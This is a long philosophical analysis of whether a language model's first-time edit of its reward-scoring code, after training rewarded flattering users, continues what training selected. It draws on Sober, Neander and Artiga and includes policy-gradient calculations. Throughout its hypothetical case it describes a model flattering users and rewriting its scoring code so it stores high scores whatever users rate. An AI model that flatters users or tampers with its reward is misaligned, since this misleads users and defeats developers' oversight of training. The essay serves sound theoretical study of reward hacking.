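# How broadly to describe the behavior that training selected, and whether a first-time reward edit falls under it

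## A reward edit that training never rewarded

Reward tampering is interference by an AI system with the process that computes its reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out behavior, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. Developers use this method, among other things, to turn a language model (a network that produces text) into an assistant. The reward stands in for what the developers want, but a system can sometimes raise it without giving them that. It can do so mildly, by telling users what they like to hear, or drastically, by changing the code that computes the reward.

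Suppose a system with a history of the mild behavior edits its reward for the first time. Whether the edit is more of what training selected or a different kind of behavior depends on how broadly one describes what training selected. Philosophers of biology, philosophers of mind and psychologists of learning have long argued about similar choices, mostly in describing animals.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on 800 of its answers to users' questions, half of which praise the user. Users rate each answer, and a short program, the scoring code, converts the rating into a score and stores it. Answers with praise score 8 and those without score 5. The two groups are equally accurate and useful, so the three extra points reward only the praise. By the end of training, the model praises nearly every user. The developer later gives it access to files, including the scoring code,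 and the model edits the code so that it stores high scores regardless of users' ratings. The model never did this during training, when it had no files to edit. This is a first-time edit, meaning a change that a model makes to the code that computes its reward when no such change has ever earned reward.

In reinforcement learning, the model's policy is its rule for choosing a response, which gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reward is the number that the training algorithm receives for a response, here 8 or 5. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the response. The average reward over the 800 answers is 6.5. Many algorithms compare each reward with such an average, so an answer with praise, at 1.5 above it, becomes more probable, and a plain answer, at 1.5 below, becomes less probable.

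### What a behavior is for

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that most philosophers who use functions to explain mental content distinguish functions from side effects by their history. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, while the noise contributed nothing. The selected-effect function of a trait or behavior is the effect of its past instances that explains why it stayed or spread. Because this function depends on history, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so we can say that it is failing to perform its function.

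Hearts owe their functions to natural selection over many generations. A model's habit of praise comes from a single training run in which nothing reproduces, so one may doubt that this is selection at all. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury has raised that doubt about learning in general. Kingsbury holds that selection requires reproduction, and that a process that only keeps some items and drops others is sorting.

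Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, answer that requiring reproduction is arbitrary. For them it is enough that some items persist longer than their rivals because of an effect they have. In their example, a rat is in an unfamiliar place with red things, which it can eat, and blue things, which it cannot. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that starts feeding. When the rat tries a red thing, it gets food, and the connection from the red neuron stays. When it tries a blue thing, it gets no reward, and the connection from the blue neuron disappears. Neither connection has copied itself, but the red neuron's connection lasted longer because it led to successful feeding, so on this account its function is to cause feeding.

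Persistence alone is too weak a condition for having a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness is a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks are not competing, since how fast one wears away doesn't affect the others. Functions require a population whose members affect one another's chances. Answers with praise and plain answers meet this condition because a policy's probabilities for a given prompt add up to one, so when answers with praise become more likely, the alternatives together become less likely.

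In a simple setting the likeness to natural selection is exact. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that one model of reinforcement learning, in the limit of continuous time, follows the replicator equation, which describes how a type's share of a population grows when the type does better than average. Write p for the probability of praise. The average score is 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p, and the equation becomes

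dp/dt = p[8 − (5 + 3p)] = 3p(1 − p).

Praise spreads slowly when it is rare, fastest when p is one half, and slowly again when it is nearly universal. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses an equation of the same form for the spread of long beaks among finches, with the advantage of a long beak in place of the 3.

Several writers have applied the idea to trained networks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as artificial selection. They take the function of a configuration of weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, to be its part in reducing error. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower error, but they do not think the difference matters because both processes yield a standard of normal and abnormal performance. Arthur's definition of selection requires random variation, but he still includes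 training by comparing it to selective breeding.

These arguments are about weights, but others come closer to behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model whose trainers reward truthful answers acquires the function of producing true statements, in addition to its immediate function of predicting the next word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking which factors stabilized the model's dispositions during training. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, disagrees. Training from human feedback is a small addition to the training on text that gives models most of their abilities, and Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states have meaning.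 This objection has some force against claims about meaning, but it does not count against the claim that feedback favored praise over plain answers, which is all the hypothetical case requires.

### Why the edit needs a type

One criterion, suggested by selected-effect functions, is that a behavior counts as reward tampering if training selected its type for earning reward without doing the task. In the case above, the task is to give accurate and useful answers, and the three extra points came without any gain in accuracy or usefulness.

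A simpler criterion, based only on what the model did to the scoring code, would count the edit as tampering. But the historical criterion can make distinctions that the simpler one cannot. A model that fixes a real bug in the code, and happens to raise its own scores, is not tampering unless the fix belongs to a type of behavior that training selected for capturing reward. A botched edit that sets every score to zero may still be tampering, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. One drawback is that flattery also meets the historical criterion, while most people would reserve the word "tampering" for interference with the scoring machinery. The criterion could also require that the behavior touch that machinery, but this would not settle the dispute about the edit, which does touch it.

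The edit cannot meet the criterion on its own record, because it has none. There was no edit among the 800 answers, so no difference in reward ever favored editing over its alternatives. The same holds in the replicator equation, where a type grows in proportion to its current share, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero however well it would have done.

In a real network, an update that makes praise more likely also changes weights that govern other behavior, so training may well have made a reward edit more likely without ever rewarding one. But becoming more likely does not give the edit a function. Selection for hearts that pump blood also made thumping more common, yet thumping is not a function of the heart. If the edit has a selected-effect function at all, it is because the edit belongs to a type of behavior whose earlier instances earned reward.

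Membership in a type is nothing exotic. A heart that has never once pumped has the function of pumping because of what other hearts did. With hearts, though, descent settles which type an item belongs to. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg, in a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, first trace the lineage that connects a trait to its ancestors through inheritance, and then divide the lineage at the points where selection for a given effect started or stopped. Nothing like this is available for the edit. An answer with praise is not its parent. The same network produced both, but the same network also produced the plain answers and everything else the model has ever written. What could join the edit to the 400 high-scoring answers is a description that is true of all of them. (Garson and Papineau discuss another route, by which a novel item takes its function from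 the mechanism that produced it.)

### Five descriptions of one record

At least five descriptions fit the record of the 800 answers. Each names something that the 400 answers with praise had and the 400 plain answers lacked or had less of.

- Using words of praise. The edit contains no such words, so this description leaves it out.
- Flattering the user. This allows for any wording, and for admiration that uses none of the stock phrases. It is the narrow description, and it leaves the edit out too: a change to a file that the user never sees flatters nobody.
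- Raising the user's rating. Flattery does this, and so would a good joke or a better answer. The edit leaves the user's rating where it was and changes what the scoring code does with it.
- Satisfying the evaluator by any available means. This is the wide description. Whether it covers the edit depends on who or what the evaluator is.
- Getting reward. This covers the edit without difficulty.

The wide description is ambiguous because "evaluator" can mean the user or the scoring process, which runs from the rating to the stored number. If it means the user, the edit satisfies no one, because the user's opinion of the answer doesn't change. If it means the scoring process, the edit fully satisfies it, but "satisfying" then means little more than getting a high number out of the process, and the wide description comes close to "getting reward".

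Actual training offers even more candidates. In the procedure Williams describes, human reviewers compare pairs of responses, and their preferences are used to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any response a number. The reward model then replaces the reviewers while the language model trains. A reviewer, the reward model and the program that passes on its output could each be called the evaluator, and a model could satisfy one of them without satisfying the others. The wide description covers the edit only if "evaluator" means the whole scoring process, so the phrase must have that sense in this dispute.

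### Two questions within grain

The five descriptions differ in grain, or how broad they are. Grain depends on two separate things, how many means a description covers and how far along the chain of effects it reaches. A description can cover only certain words, flattery of every sort, or anything that works. In the hypothetical case, praise led to the user's approval, then to a high rating, and then to a high stored score, and a description can stop at any of these links.

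One can answer the two questions independently, as the following combinations show.

| Where the description ends | By flattery | By any available means |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | Leaves the edit out | Leaves the edit out |
| The stored score | Leaves the edit out | Covers the edit |

"Raising the stored score by flattery" names the final result, the stored score, but leaves the edit out because the edit raises the score without flattery. "Winning the user's approval by any available means" covers jokes, favors and lies, but not the edit, which doesn't involve the user's approval. The edit falls under the selected type only if the description both names the stored score as the result and allows any means of raising it.

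Showing that the model learned a very general strategy for pleasing people would settle how many means the description should cover, but the edit could still fall outside it. Showing that the stored score, not the user's approval, drove the updates would settle where the description should end, but not whether it should include every way of raising the score or only the one the model had used.

The record alone cannot settle either question. In each of the 400 answers, praise was followed by approval, a high rating and a high score, and the model used no means other than flattery. Choosing one description over another therefore requires a principle beyond the list of what earned reward. One candidate is Elliott Sober's distinction between the property that caused an item to be selected and the properties that merely came along with it.

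### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers usually use the example of a frog to work through these questions. *Rana pipiens* shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its natural surroundings these are often flies, but a pellet from a BB gun can trigger the same response. Some state inside the frog connects eye and tongue, and philosophers debate what that state represents. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists the plausible answers as a fly, food, or merely a small, dark, moving thing, and a pellet does not seem to be among them.

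On the crudest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so the state means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The disjunction problem is to explain why the state means "fly" and not "fly or pellet". It also arises for people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the thought "cat" is about everything that causes it, then it is about cats or crumpled paper, and nobody can ever mistake crumpled paper for a cat.

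In the frog's case, we can answer the question by looking at selection history. Catching flies fed ancestral frogs and so helped preserve the mechanism, while catching pellets, if it ever happened, did neither. Bergman therefore excludes pellets.

The disjunction problem concerns how many means a description covers. Its counterpart in training is the description "flattering the user or editing the scoring code", which is also true of all 400 answers with praise, since each one flatters the user. The training history rules it out as what training selected in the same way, because editing the code never contributed to the reward. A defender of the wide description can accept that. They claim that training selected something more general, of which flattery and editing are both instances, rather than selecting each separately.

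Setting the pellet aside, three candidates remain for the frog: "small, dark, moving thing," "fly" and "food." Its selection history supports all three. The frog detects small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. Each step helps explain how its ancestors survived. The indeterminacy problem is that one selection history fits several accounts of what a trait is for. In the frog, these accounts differ in how far along the chain they reach. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's point that "small, dark, moving thing" makes the state more likely to be correct whenever it occurs, while "food" makes a correct state worth more to the frog.

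The choice of description decides whether a given event is a success or a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Fred Dretske's example of a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where it can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacterium upward to its death. The magnets have then failed if they are for finding oxygen-free sediment, but worked perfectly if they are for following the local magnetic field. Williams gives a similar case for a language model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting the most likely next word.

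How many means a description covers is a separate question from how far along the chain it reaches, but the answer to one can change what follows from the answer to the other, and the comparison with the frog can mislead here. A description of the frog's state that stops at "small, dark, moving thing" covers the pellet, while one that continues to "food" excludes it, because the pellet looks like prey but doesn't feed the frog. The reverse is true of the edit, which looks nothing like flattery but does deliver the score. Descriptions that stop near the start of the chain exclude the edit, and only those that go all the way to the stored score can include it.

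A pale, motionless grub of a kind that no ancestral frog ever ate would be a closer counterpart to the edit than the pellet is. The grub is food, so a description that ends at food includes it, even though it is neither a fly nor a small, dark, moving thing, and no such grub has ever nourished a frog. Similarly, no edit had ever raised a score, but a description that ends at the stored score and allows any means would include this one. The pellet was excluded because pellets never did frogs any good, and that argument does not also exclude the edit.

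## Fixing the description by what caused the selection

The 400 answers with praise may also have been slightly longer than the plain answers. If so, long answers became more common during training too. Few people would conclude that training had selected wordiness, because the extra words did not cause the higher scores. This suggests that a description of the selected behavior should name the property that did cause them. The rule is attractive because the cause does not depend on who is describing the record or why.

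Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, gave the rule its standard form in 1984. As Sober (2010) restates it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says that selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better on average than organisms without it, for whatever reason. In training, the counterpart of reproductive success is a high score. If the answers with praise were also the longest ones, there was selection of both praise and length. There was selection for praise alone if praise caused the high scores and length did not, even though both descriptions fit the same 400 answers.

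### The sorting toy

Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy, a closed cylinder divided by disks with holes in them. The holes are large in the top disk and smaller in the ones below. The balls inside come in three sizes, and each size has its own color. Shaking the upright toy sorts them, so that the largest balls stay at the top and the smallest reach the bottom. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, retells the story with small balls that are red. Everything at the bottom is then both small and red, so there was selection of small balls and selection of red balls. But the balls got there because they were small. Two counterfactual statements, about what would have happened in other circumstances, bring this out:

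- If a ball had been red but not small, it would not have reached the bottom.
- If a ball had been small but not red, it would still have reached the bottom.

Both are true, so the toy selects for smallness and not for redness.

Every small ball in the toy is red, so a list of where each ball ended up could not establish either statement. Both follow from how the toy works, since its holes stop large balls whatever their color. Painting a small ball blue and shaking the toy again would test this.

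The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that natural selection can favor one of two traits that always occur together. They argue that selection has no mind to tell the traits apart. They accept that experiments can separate causes elsewhere. For example, someone who gets tipsy on Scotch with ice can try Scotch without ice, and then ice water without Scotch. Elliott Sober replies that biologists do the same thing when they disable one of two linked genes and then the other, and that a claim about selection for a trait is a causal claim of this kind.

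Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that what a sieve selects depends on its user's purpose. A cook sifting flour wants the small particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate "the name of the game", meaning which particles count as selected, before the toy selects for being small rather than large. Either way, the toy sorts by size, not color. In nature, survival and reproduction determine what counts as selected, and in training the developer determines it by choosing an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more probable.

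### Praising and pleasing

In the record of 800 answers, praise and a high score always occur together, so the record alone cannot show whether answers scored high because of the praise or because of something that went with it, such as pleasing the user.

Suppose the record also contained 100 answers that praised users who dislike praise, each scored 3, and 100 answers that agreed with the user's opinions without praising anyone, each scored 8. Suppose too that the users who dislike praise would have given a plain answer the usual 5, so harsh scoring in general doesn't explain their low scores.

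| Answers | Number | Contains praise | Pleases the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for users who like it | 400 | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Plain answers | 400 | No | No | 5 |
| Praise for users who dislike it | 100 | Yes | No | 3 |
| Agreement without praise | 100 | No | Yes | 8 |

Answers with praise still score higher on average, at 7.0 against 5.6 for the rest, so there is still selection of praise. But there are now cases to support the two counterfactuals. Answers that praised without pleasing the user scored 3, while those that pleased the user without praising scored 8. Praise made no difference to the score among answers that pleased the user, and it lowered the score among the others. By this test, "pleasing the user" is therefore a better description than "praising".

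Sober's rule succeeds here. It replaces a description of only the surface of the answers with one that explains their scores, and it does so without relying on taste. The new description is also broader, since a good joke or a favor would please users too. It doesn't yet cover the reward edit, because the edit pleases nobody.

The wide description, "satisfying the evaluator by any available means", goes beyond "pleasing the user" in two ways, and the enlarged record provides no evidence for or against either. First, it treats the stored score, rather than the user's approval, as the end result. The score followed the approval in all 1,000 answers, so the record can't distinguish them. Second, it covers means that the model never tried. Every high-scoring answer used praise or agreement, so "pleasing the user by praise or agreement" fits the record as well as "pleasing the user by any available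 means".

Adding more answers would not remove the second difficulty. If 100 jokes also scored 8, the narrower description would become "by praise, agreement or jokes" and would fit again. A record contains only means that have been tried, so a list of those means will always fit it. The list looks more contrived beside the general description as it grows, but how contrived a description looks is not a causal property of the answers.

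### The target-of-selection argument

Because we know how the toy works, we know what would happen to a small blue ball even if we have never seen one in it. The same kind of reasoning might fill the gaps in a record. Many philosophers have reasoned this way about the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, and Artiga calls this the target-of-selection argument.

The argument's first case is whether a frog's mechanism is for detecting flies or dark moving dots. If the dots had been pellets instead of flies, for example, frogs would not have evolved a mechanism for detecting them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for detecting red triangles. Because frogs would still have evolved to detect flies that looked different, but not dots that weren't flies, the mechanism is for detecting flies, and dots are only the way it finds them.

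The difficulty is that the argument can be used to reach different conclusions. Kim Sterelny uses it to conclude that the frog's state represents a fly, while Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro conclude that the state represents food. They reason that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for detecting whatever was food instead. Artiga thinks Carolyn Price also relies on the argument, although she officially rejects it, in holding that the state represents something like a nutritious fly.

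Suppose that, in the hypothetical case, a fault in the scoring code had stored a 3 for some answers that users liked and an 8 for some that they disliked. Training would have made those liked answers less probable and those disliked answers more probable. By the reasoning that moved from dots to flies, the model's behavior was for raising the stored score, and pleasing users was only the way it did so.

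This is the best argument for counting the edit as part of the selected type. It requires only knowledge of how the training algorithm works, not an edit in the record, and a developer knows the algorithm in far more detail than a biologist knows the ancestors of frogs. Sober also offers a reply to the objection that "raising the stored score" is too general to be a real cause, which is that a property can be causally important even though it takes many forms. For example, there can be selection for producing equal numbers of sons and daughters even though parents can do this through many different bodily mechanisms.

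### Everything becomes selection for reward

In 1995 the philosophers Goode and Griffiths objected that the target-of-selection argument proves too much. Selection favored catching flies only because doing so increased the frog's fitness, and if catching something else had increased its fitness, selection would have favored that instead. By the argument's own standard, then, the frog's state represents "a fitness-enhancing thing" rather than a fly or food.

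They make the same point with the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Sober's test separates these properties correctly. A heavy coat that was not warm would not have spread, and a warm coat that was not heavy would have, so there was selection for warmth and only selection of heaviness. But a warm coat that did not increase fitness would not have spread either, whereas a coat that increased fitness without being warm would have, so the test also seems to show that there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and none for being warm. Artiga notes that this result would extend to every representation that natural selection has produced, so that whatever an animal perceived, it would be representing a fitness-enhancing thing.

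The same result follows from the mathematics of a standard method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy gives to answer a on prompt x. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of π(a | x) r(a) over all possible answers, where r(a) is the reward for answer a. Training should change the network's weights, θ, in the direction that increases this sum fastest. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, that direction is

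∇ Σ π(a | x) r(a) = Σ π(a | x) r(a) ∇ log π(a | x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself produces, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled answer it makes the change

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(a | x),

where η sets the size of the step and b is a baseline, usually some average of the rewards. Subtracting the baseline does not alter the average direction, because the probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of a constant is zero.

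In the enlarged record the mean score is (400 × 8 + 400 × 5 + 100 × 3 + 100 × 8) / 1,000, or 6.3. With this as the baseline, the four groups of answers receive these weights:

| Answers | Score | Weight (r − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for users who like it | 8 | +1.7 |
| Plain answers | 5 | −1.3 |
| Praise for users who dislike it | 3 | −3.3 |
| Agreement without praise | 8 | +1.7 |

The last term of the update, ∇ log π(a | x), depends on the answer and determines which behavior the update affects, but only r − b determines whether the update strengthens or weakens that behavior. Agreement and praise that works both receive +1.7, and a successful edit with a score of 8 would have too. So both counterfactuals hold for any behavior this method has strengthened. The same behavior with a low reward would have become less probable, and a different behavior with the same high reward would have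 become more probable. Every strengthened behavior would therefore count as selected for "getting reward".

New evidence could only move the description further toward reward, because the update follows the score whenever the score differs from something earlier in the chain. Praise that failed to please the user counted against describing the behavior as praise. If a faulty program failed to record a user's approval, that would likewise count against describing it as getting approval. No observation could make the test favor "pleasing the user" over "getting reward", because training never strengthens an answer for pleasing a user when its score is low.

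The historical criterion then fails to distinguish a model with a history of capturing reward from a model without one, as it was supposed to. Suppose this method has trained a model only on arithmetic, with a point for each correct sum and no opportunity to flatter anyone. Its correct sums also became more probable because they got reward. If "getting reward" is the right description, a reward edit by the arithmetic model continues its selected type of behavior just as much as an edit by the flatterer does, and so does every correct sum. The criterion's other condition, that the behavior earned reward without doing the task, could still separate the two models, but the description of what training selected would then contribute nothing.

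### Whether the descriptions compete

Goode and Griffiths think it is a mistake to treat the descriptions as rivals. A version of the toy that lets through only balls that reflect red light selects for redness, and it also selects for color and not for size. Yet Sober's test, applied to redness and color, would seem to make us choose between them. Because balls of other colors stay at the top, the toy would select for redness and not for color, which is absurd. Redness competes with blueness, and color competes with size, but redness and color do not compete because they belong to different levels. In the same way, the bear's coat increases fitness by being warm. The more general explanation adds to the more specific one and does not replace it, so Goode and Griffiths accept more than one description of the frog.

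Artiga replies that this diagnosis does not fit the frog or the bear. Redness and color are unsuitable for the test because nothing can be red without having a color. It therefore makes no sense to ask what would happen to a red ball without one. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, for instance in a hot climate. Likewise, flies may not be nutritious, and food can be neither small nor dark. Because these properties can occur separately, we can ask the questions that Sober's test requires. Artiga admits that fitness itself is an awkward example, since philosophers disagree about what kind of property it is.

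For the reward edit, each side is right about one of the two questions of grain. The question about means is like the case of redness and color. An answer that raises the score by flattery necessarily raises it by some means, so Sober's test cannot favor either description over the other. The question of how far along the chain the description reaches is like the case of warmth and fitness. A user can approve of an answer while a faulty program stores a 3, so approval and score can vary separately. Goode and Griffiths's diagnosis therefore gives no reason to refuse the comparison, and the update formula settles it.

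Artiga's second criticism is of the target-of-selection argument itself. Sober changes one property of the ball, imagining a small one that is not red, and asks whether the same toy would give the same result. The argument about the frog cannot reach a verdict this way. Frogs with the present mechanism would have starved if flies had not been nutritious, and also if flies had not been small, dark, moving things, because the frogs could not have detected them. To get a verdict, we have to imagine frogs that survived by evolving a different mechanism. This changes the outcome along with the cause, whereas Sober's test is about what produced the actual outcome.

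Artiga argues that the two cases differ because the color of the balls had no effect on where they landed, while all the candidates for the frog affected selection. Sober's test separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and it was not designed to choose among several real causes. Artiga makes a similar point in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* about dragonflies, which have neurons that respond to small moving targets and which catch about 95% of the prey they pursue. The prey was small enough, nutritious and free of poison, and each of these facts helps explain why selection favored the neurons.

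The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in a gene that might have spread among antelopes. The gene changed the shape of their hemoglobin, which increased their oxygen uptake. This let them graze on higher ground, where the richer summer pasture improved their health. Each of these effects helped the gene spread, so there was selection for all of them.

The complaint about changing the outcome has less force for training, because one can examine a single update. If the answer, the network and the algorithm stay the same but the 8 is replaced with a 3, the weight changes from +1.7 to −3.3. This doesn't require imagining a model with a different history. But the point about multiple causes carries over completely. The score was the last link before the update, and the earlier links were also causes of the update because they affected the score. Similarly, a warm coat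 helps a bear to reproduce only by keeping it alive, but warmth is still a cause of the bear's success. The update formula shows that getting reward was one of the things that training selected for, but doesn't rule out that training also selected for pleasing the user.

Artiga's last objection concerns counterfactuals about whole histories. Suppose flies had lacked a certain protein that frogs need. Frogs might have evolved to hunt another animal that contained it. Or, if the other animals were too fast or poisonous, they might have kept eating flies and adapted to a different protein. On the target-of-selection argument, whether frogs today represent flies or the protein would depend on which would have happened, and so on how hard it is to catch animals that frogs have never hunted. Artiga finds this implausible. Similarly, we can ask what the model would have learned if flattery had earned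 no reward. It might have learned to joke, to give better answers, or to edit files if it had been able to. The answer depends on what would have been easy for the network to learn, and it would be strange if that determined what training selected in a run where flattery was rewarded.

### Counting only what varied

One repair keeps Sober's rule but limits it to properties that varied among the competing variants, meaning the alternative behaviors present in training. Sober already says that a trait under selection makes organisms do better than the alternatives present in the population do. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues include the same condition in a general definition of selected-effect functions. The ancestral population must have contained variation, and the effect must have given the trait's bearers more offspring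 than they would have had with an alternative that existed there.

The way biologists pick out causes independently supports the restriction. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, discusses why they treat genes as causes and much of the rest of the cell as background, although both are necessary. Many things can affect the color of a fruit fly's eyes. But if the flies in an experiment differ in only one relevant gene, that gene accounts for the actual differences in color, and the other factors are causes that could have made a difference but didn't.

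This fix is easier to apply to a model than to an animal, because a developer can store every answer sampled in training along with its score. The variants that an animal's trait outcompeted millions of years ago have usually left no record.

All 1,000 answers left the scoring code alone, so training did not select for leaving it alone. A developer who says that the model learned "to please users without touching the scoring code" adds a restriction that no difference in reward supported. Training also did not select the arithmetic model for pleasing people, because none of its answers pleased anyone more than the others did.

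The repair does not automatically exclude "getting reward". Every answer received some score, but the scores were 8, 5 and 3, so the answers did differ in how much reward they got. Excluding it requires a further rule that a function must be a means to success and cannot be success itself. The definition that Christie and colleagues give follows this rule, because it requires an effect that caused greater reproductive output. If reward is the counterpart of reproductive output, then pleasing the user can be what training selected, but getting reward cannot. The arithmetic model and the flatterer then have different selected types again, and the edit falls outside both.

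That would quickly decide the question in favor of the narrow description, but it depends heavily on what counts as success. If success means becoming more probable, then a high reward is a cause of success and a candidate like any other. Biologists' usage does not settle the matter, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of selected effects in the antelope example continues all the way to survival and reproduction. Anyone who excludes reward by definition has also decided the case of the edit by that definition.

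The repair also makes the verdict depend on which alternative answers were in the record. If every answer had contained praise, and the answers had differed only in whether they agreed with the user, training would not have selected for praise, however much users enjoyed it. This problem arises in practice because successful training removes variation. Once the model praises nearly everyone, later updates can do little to select for praising. Biologists face a similar problem with traits that have spread to a whole population. The Encyclopedia reports Schwartz's proposal that such a trait keeps its function while there is no variation, as long as it remains useful.

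Christie and colleagues discuss a case that shows how far this dependence can go. Gouldian finches in northern Australia come in two main forms. About a quarter are aggressive birds with red heads, and the rest are milder birds with black heads. The aggressive birds win nest holes but raise fewer young when there are too many of them. If a population started with few aggressive birds and they increased, winning nest holes would count as a function of their aggression. If it started with almost nothing but aggressive birds, they would decline to the same quarter, doing worse than the milder birds throughout, and under the definition their aggression would have no such function. Likewise, two training runs could produce identical models and still differ in what they had selected. Anyone who defines functions by history has to accept some results like this, but they are a reason for caution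 when we use the definition to draw conclusions about the model as it is now.

Penalizing attempted edits during training would not necessarily settle the dispute. Suppose 50 further answers tried to change the scoring code, and a monitor caught each attempt and gave it a score of 0. The mean falls to 6.0 and each attempt receives a weight of −6.0, so training has now selected against attempted edits. If the model later makes an edit that no monitor catches, it is still a first-time edit, since no edit has ever earned reward. But a defender of the wide description can interpret the 50 attempts in the same way as the 100 answers in Sober's test that praised users who dislike praise. Those answers showed that praise did not matter apart from pleasing the user, and the defender can argue that the failed edits likewise show that editing did not matter apart from raising the score, as the wide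 description predicts.

Settling the question about means would require variation between dispositions, not just between answers. Suppose one policy would raise its score only by flattering users, and another would use any means it found. As long as training offers no files to edit and no other new means, the two can give every possible answer the same probability on every training prompt. They then earn the same rewards on average, so no difference in reward can favor one over the other. The repaired rule therefore supports neither the claim that training selected the use of any available means nor the claim that it selected flattery to the exclusion of other means. It also gives no reason to choose between "pleasing the user" and "raising the stored score", because the two varied together across all 1,000 answers. A fault in the scoring code could separate them, and the update would then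 follow the score, but no such fault occurred in this model's training.

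## Fixing the description by what the mechanism responds to

Two policies that give the same answers in training can work differently inside. One might praise a user because the prompt contains an opinion, and another because the prompt contains signs of how the answer will be scored. An account of function based on the mechanism can distinguish them, and Karen Neander developed one for perception.

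### Response functions

In Neander's sense, a mechanism responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. For example, the pineal gland produces melatonin when the light dims, and melatonin makes an animal sleepy. Many animals would do worse if the gland produced it at dawn or at random, so selection can favor producing melatonin in response to dimming light. Neander calls this a response function. The idea answers the objection that, because functions are effects, no state can have the function of having a certain cause.

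*A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez's review of Neander's 2017 book of that name, gives the formula that connects response functions to content. A perceptual state represents C if and only if the system has the function to produce that state in response to C-type events, in virtue of their being C. The last condition excludes properties to which the system is not sensitive. A frog's visual system reacts to flies because they are small, dark and moving, and is not sensitive to how nutritious they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument, selection cannot have favored a sensitivity that the system never had. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

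The same reasoning applies to learning from reward. Garson and Papineau give the example of a rat in which red things activate a connection and food preserves it. They note that Neander would say the connection represents red things, while Millikan and Papineau, whose accounts are outcome-based, would say it represents edible things. Both sides agree that the connection survived because of food.

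Neander defends the choice of visible features by pointing to how neuroscientists explain prey capture in toads. Ewert (1987), in *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms*, reports that toads identify prey by spatial and temporal features of the stimulus. They prefer a bar moving lengthwise, like a worm, to one moving crosswise, and the T5-2 neurons in their midbrain respond selectively in the same way. A dummy with a worm's shape and movement would affect these neurons much as a worm does.

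Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, identify two principles in this argument. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must extract visual content from the retinas by further processing. "Toad food" satisfies neither principle. Neander accepts describing the toad's state in terms of food for other purposes, such as making everyday sense of its behavior.

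Light reflected from the prey also causes the state, and more directly than the prey does. To exclude light as the content, Neander adds that when a system responds to one thing by responding to another, the content is the more distant of the two. The toad responds to its prey by responding to light, and not the other way round, so the content is the prey. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga doubt that this addition is consistent with the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent but gives the wrong content in some cases, possibly including smell.

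### The part's own contribution

Neander (1995), quoted in Winning's *Internal perspectivalism* (2020), proposed a more general rule: when a trait's function can be described in several ways, the description at the lowest, most mechanistic level of the analysis has priority. A trait has its higher-level effects by having its lower-level ones. The antelope with altered hemoglobin, for example, reaches better pasture by taking up more oxygen, but the hemoglobin itself contributes only the oxygen uptake. The rest depends on the animal's legs and gut.

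In the hypothetical case, the model produces only the flattery. The user provides the approval and the rating, and the scoring code turns the rating into a number. Under Neander's rule, the description therefore covers only the flattery, the first step in the chain.

The rule is less helpful for deciding how many means a description should cover. Winning imagines mice whose hearing has become tuned to the frequencies of the sound made by their main predator, a hawk. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent at those frequencies. When a mouse fails to hear one of these hawks, its hearing has malfunctioned if the function of that hearing is to detect hawks or predators, but arguably not if the function is to detect sounds. Winning argues that these descriptions differ in generality and not in mechanistic level, so the rule can't be used to choose among them.

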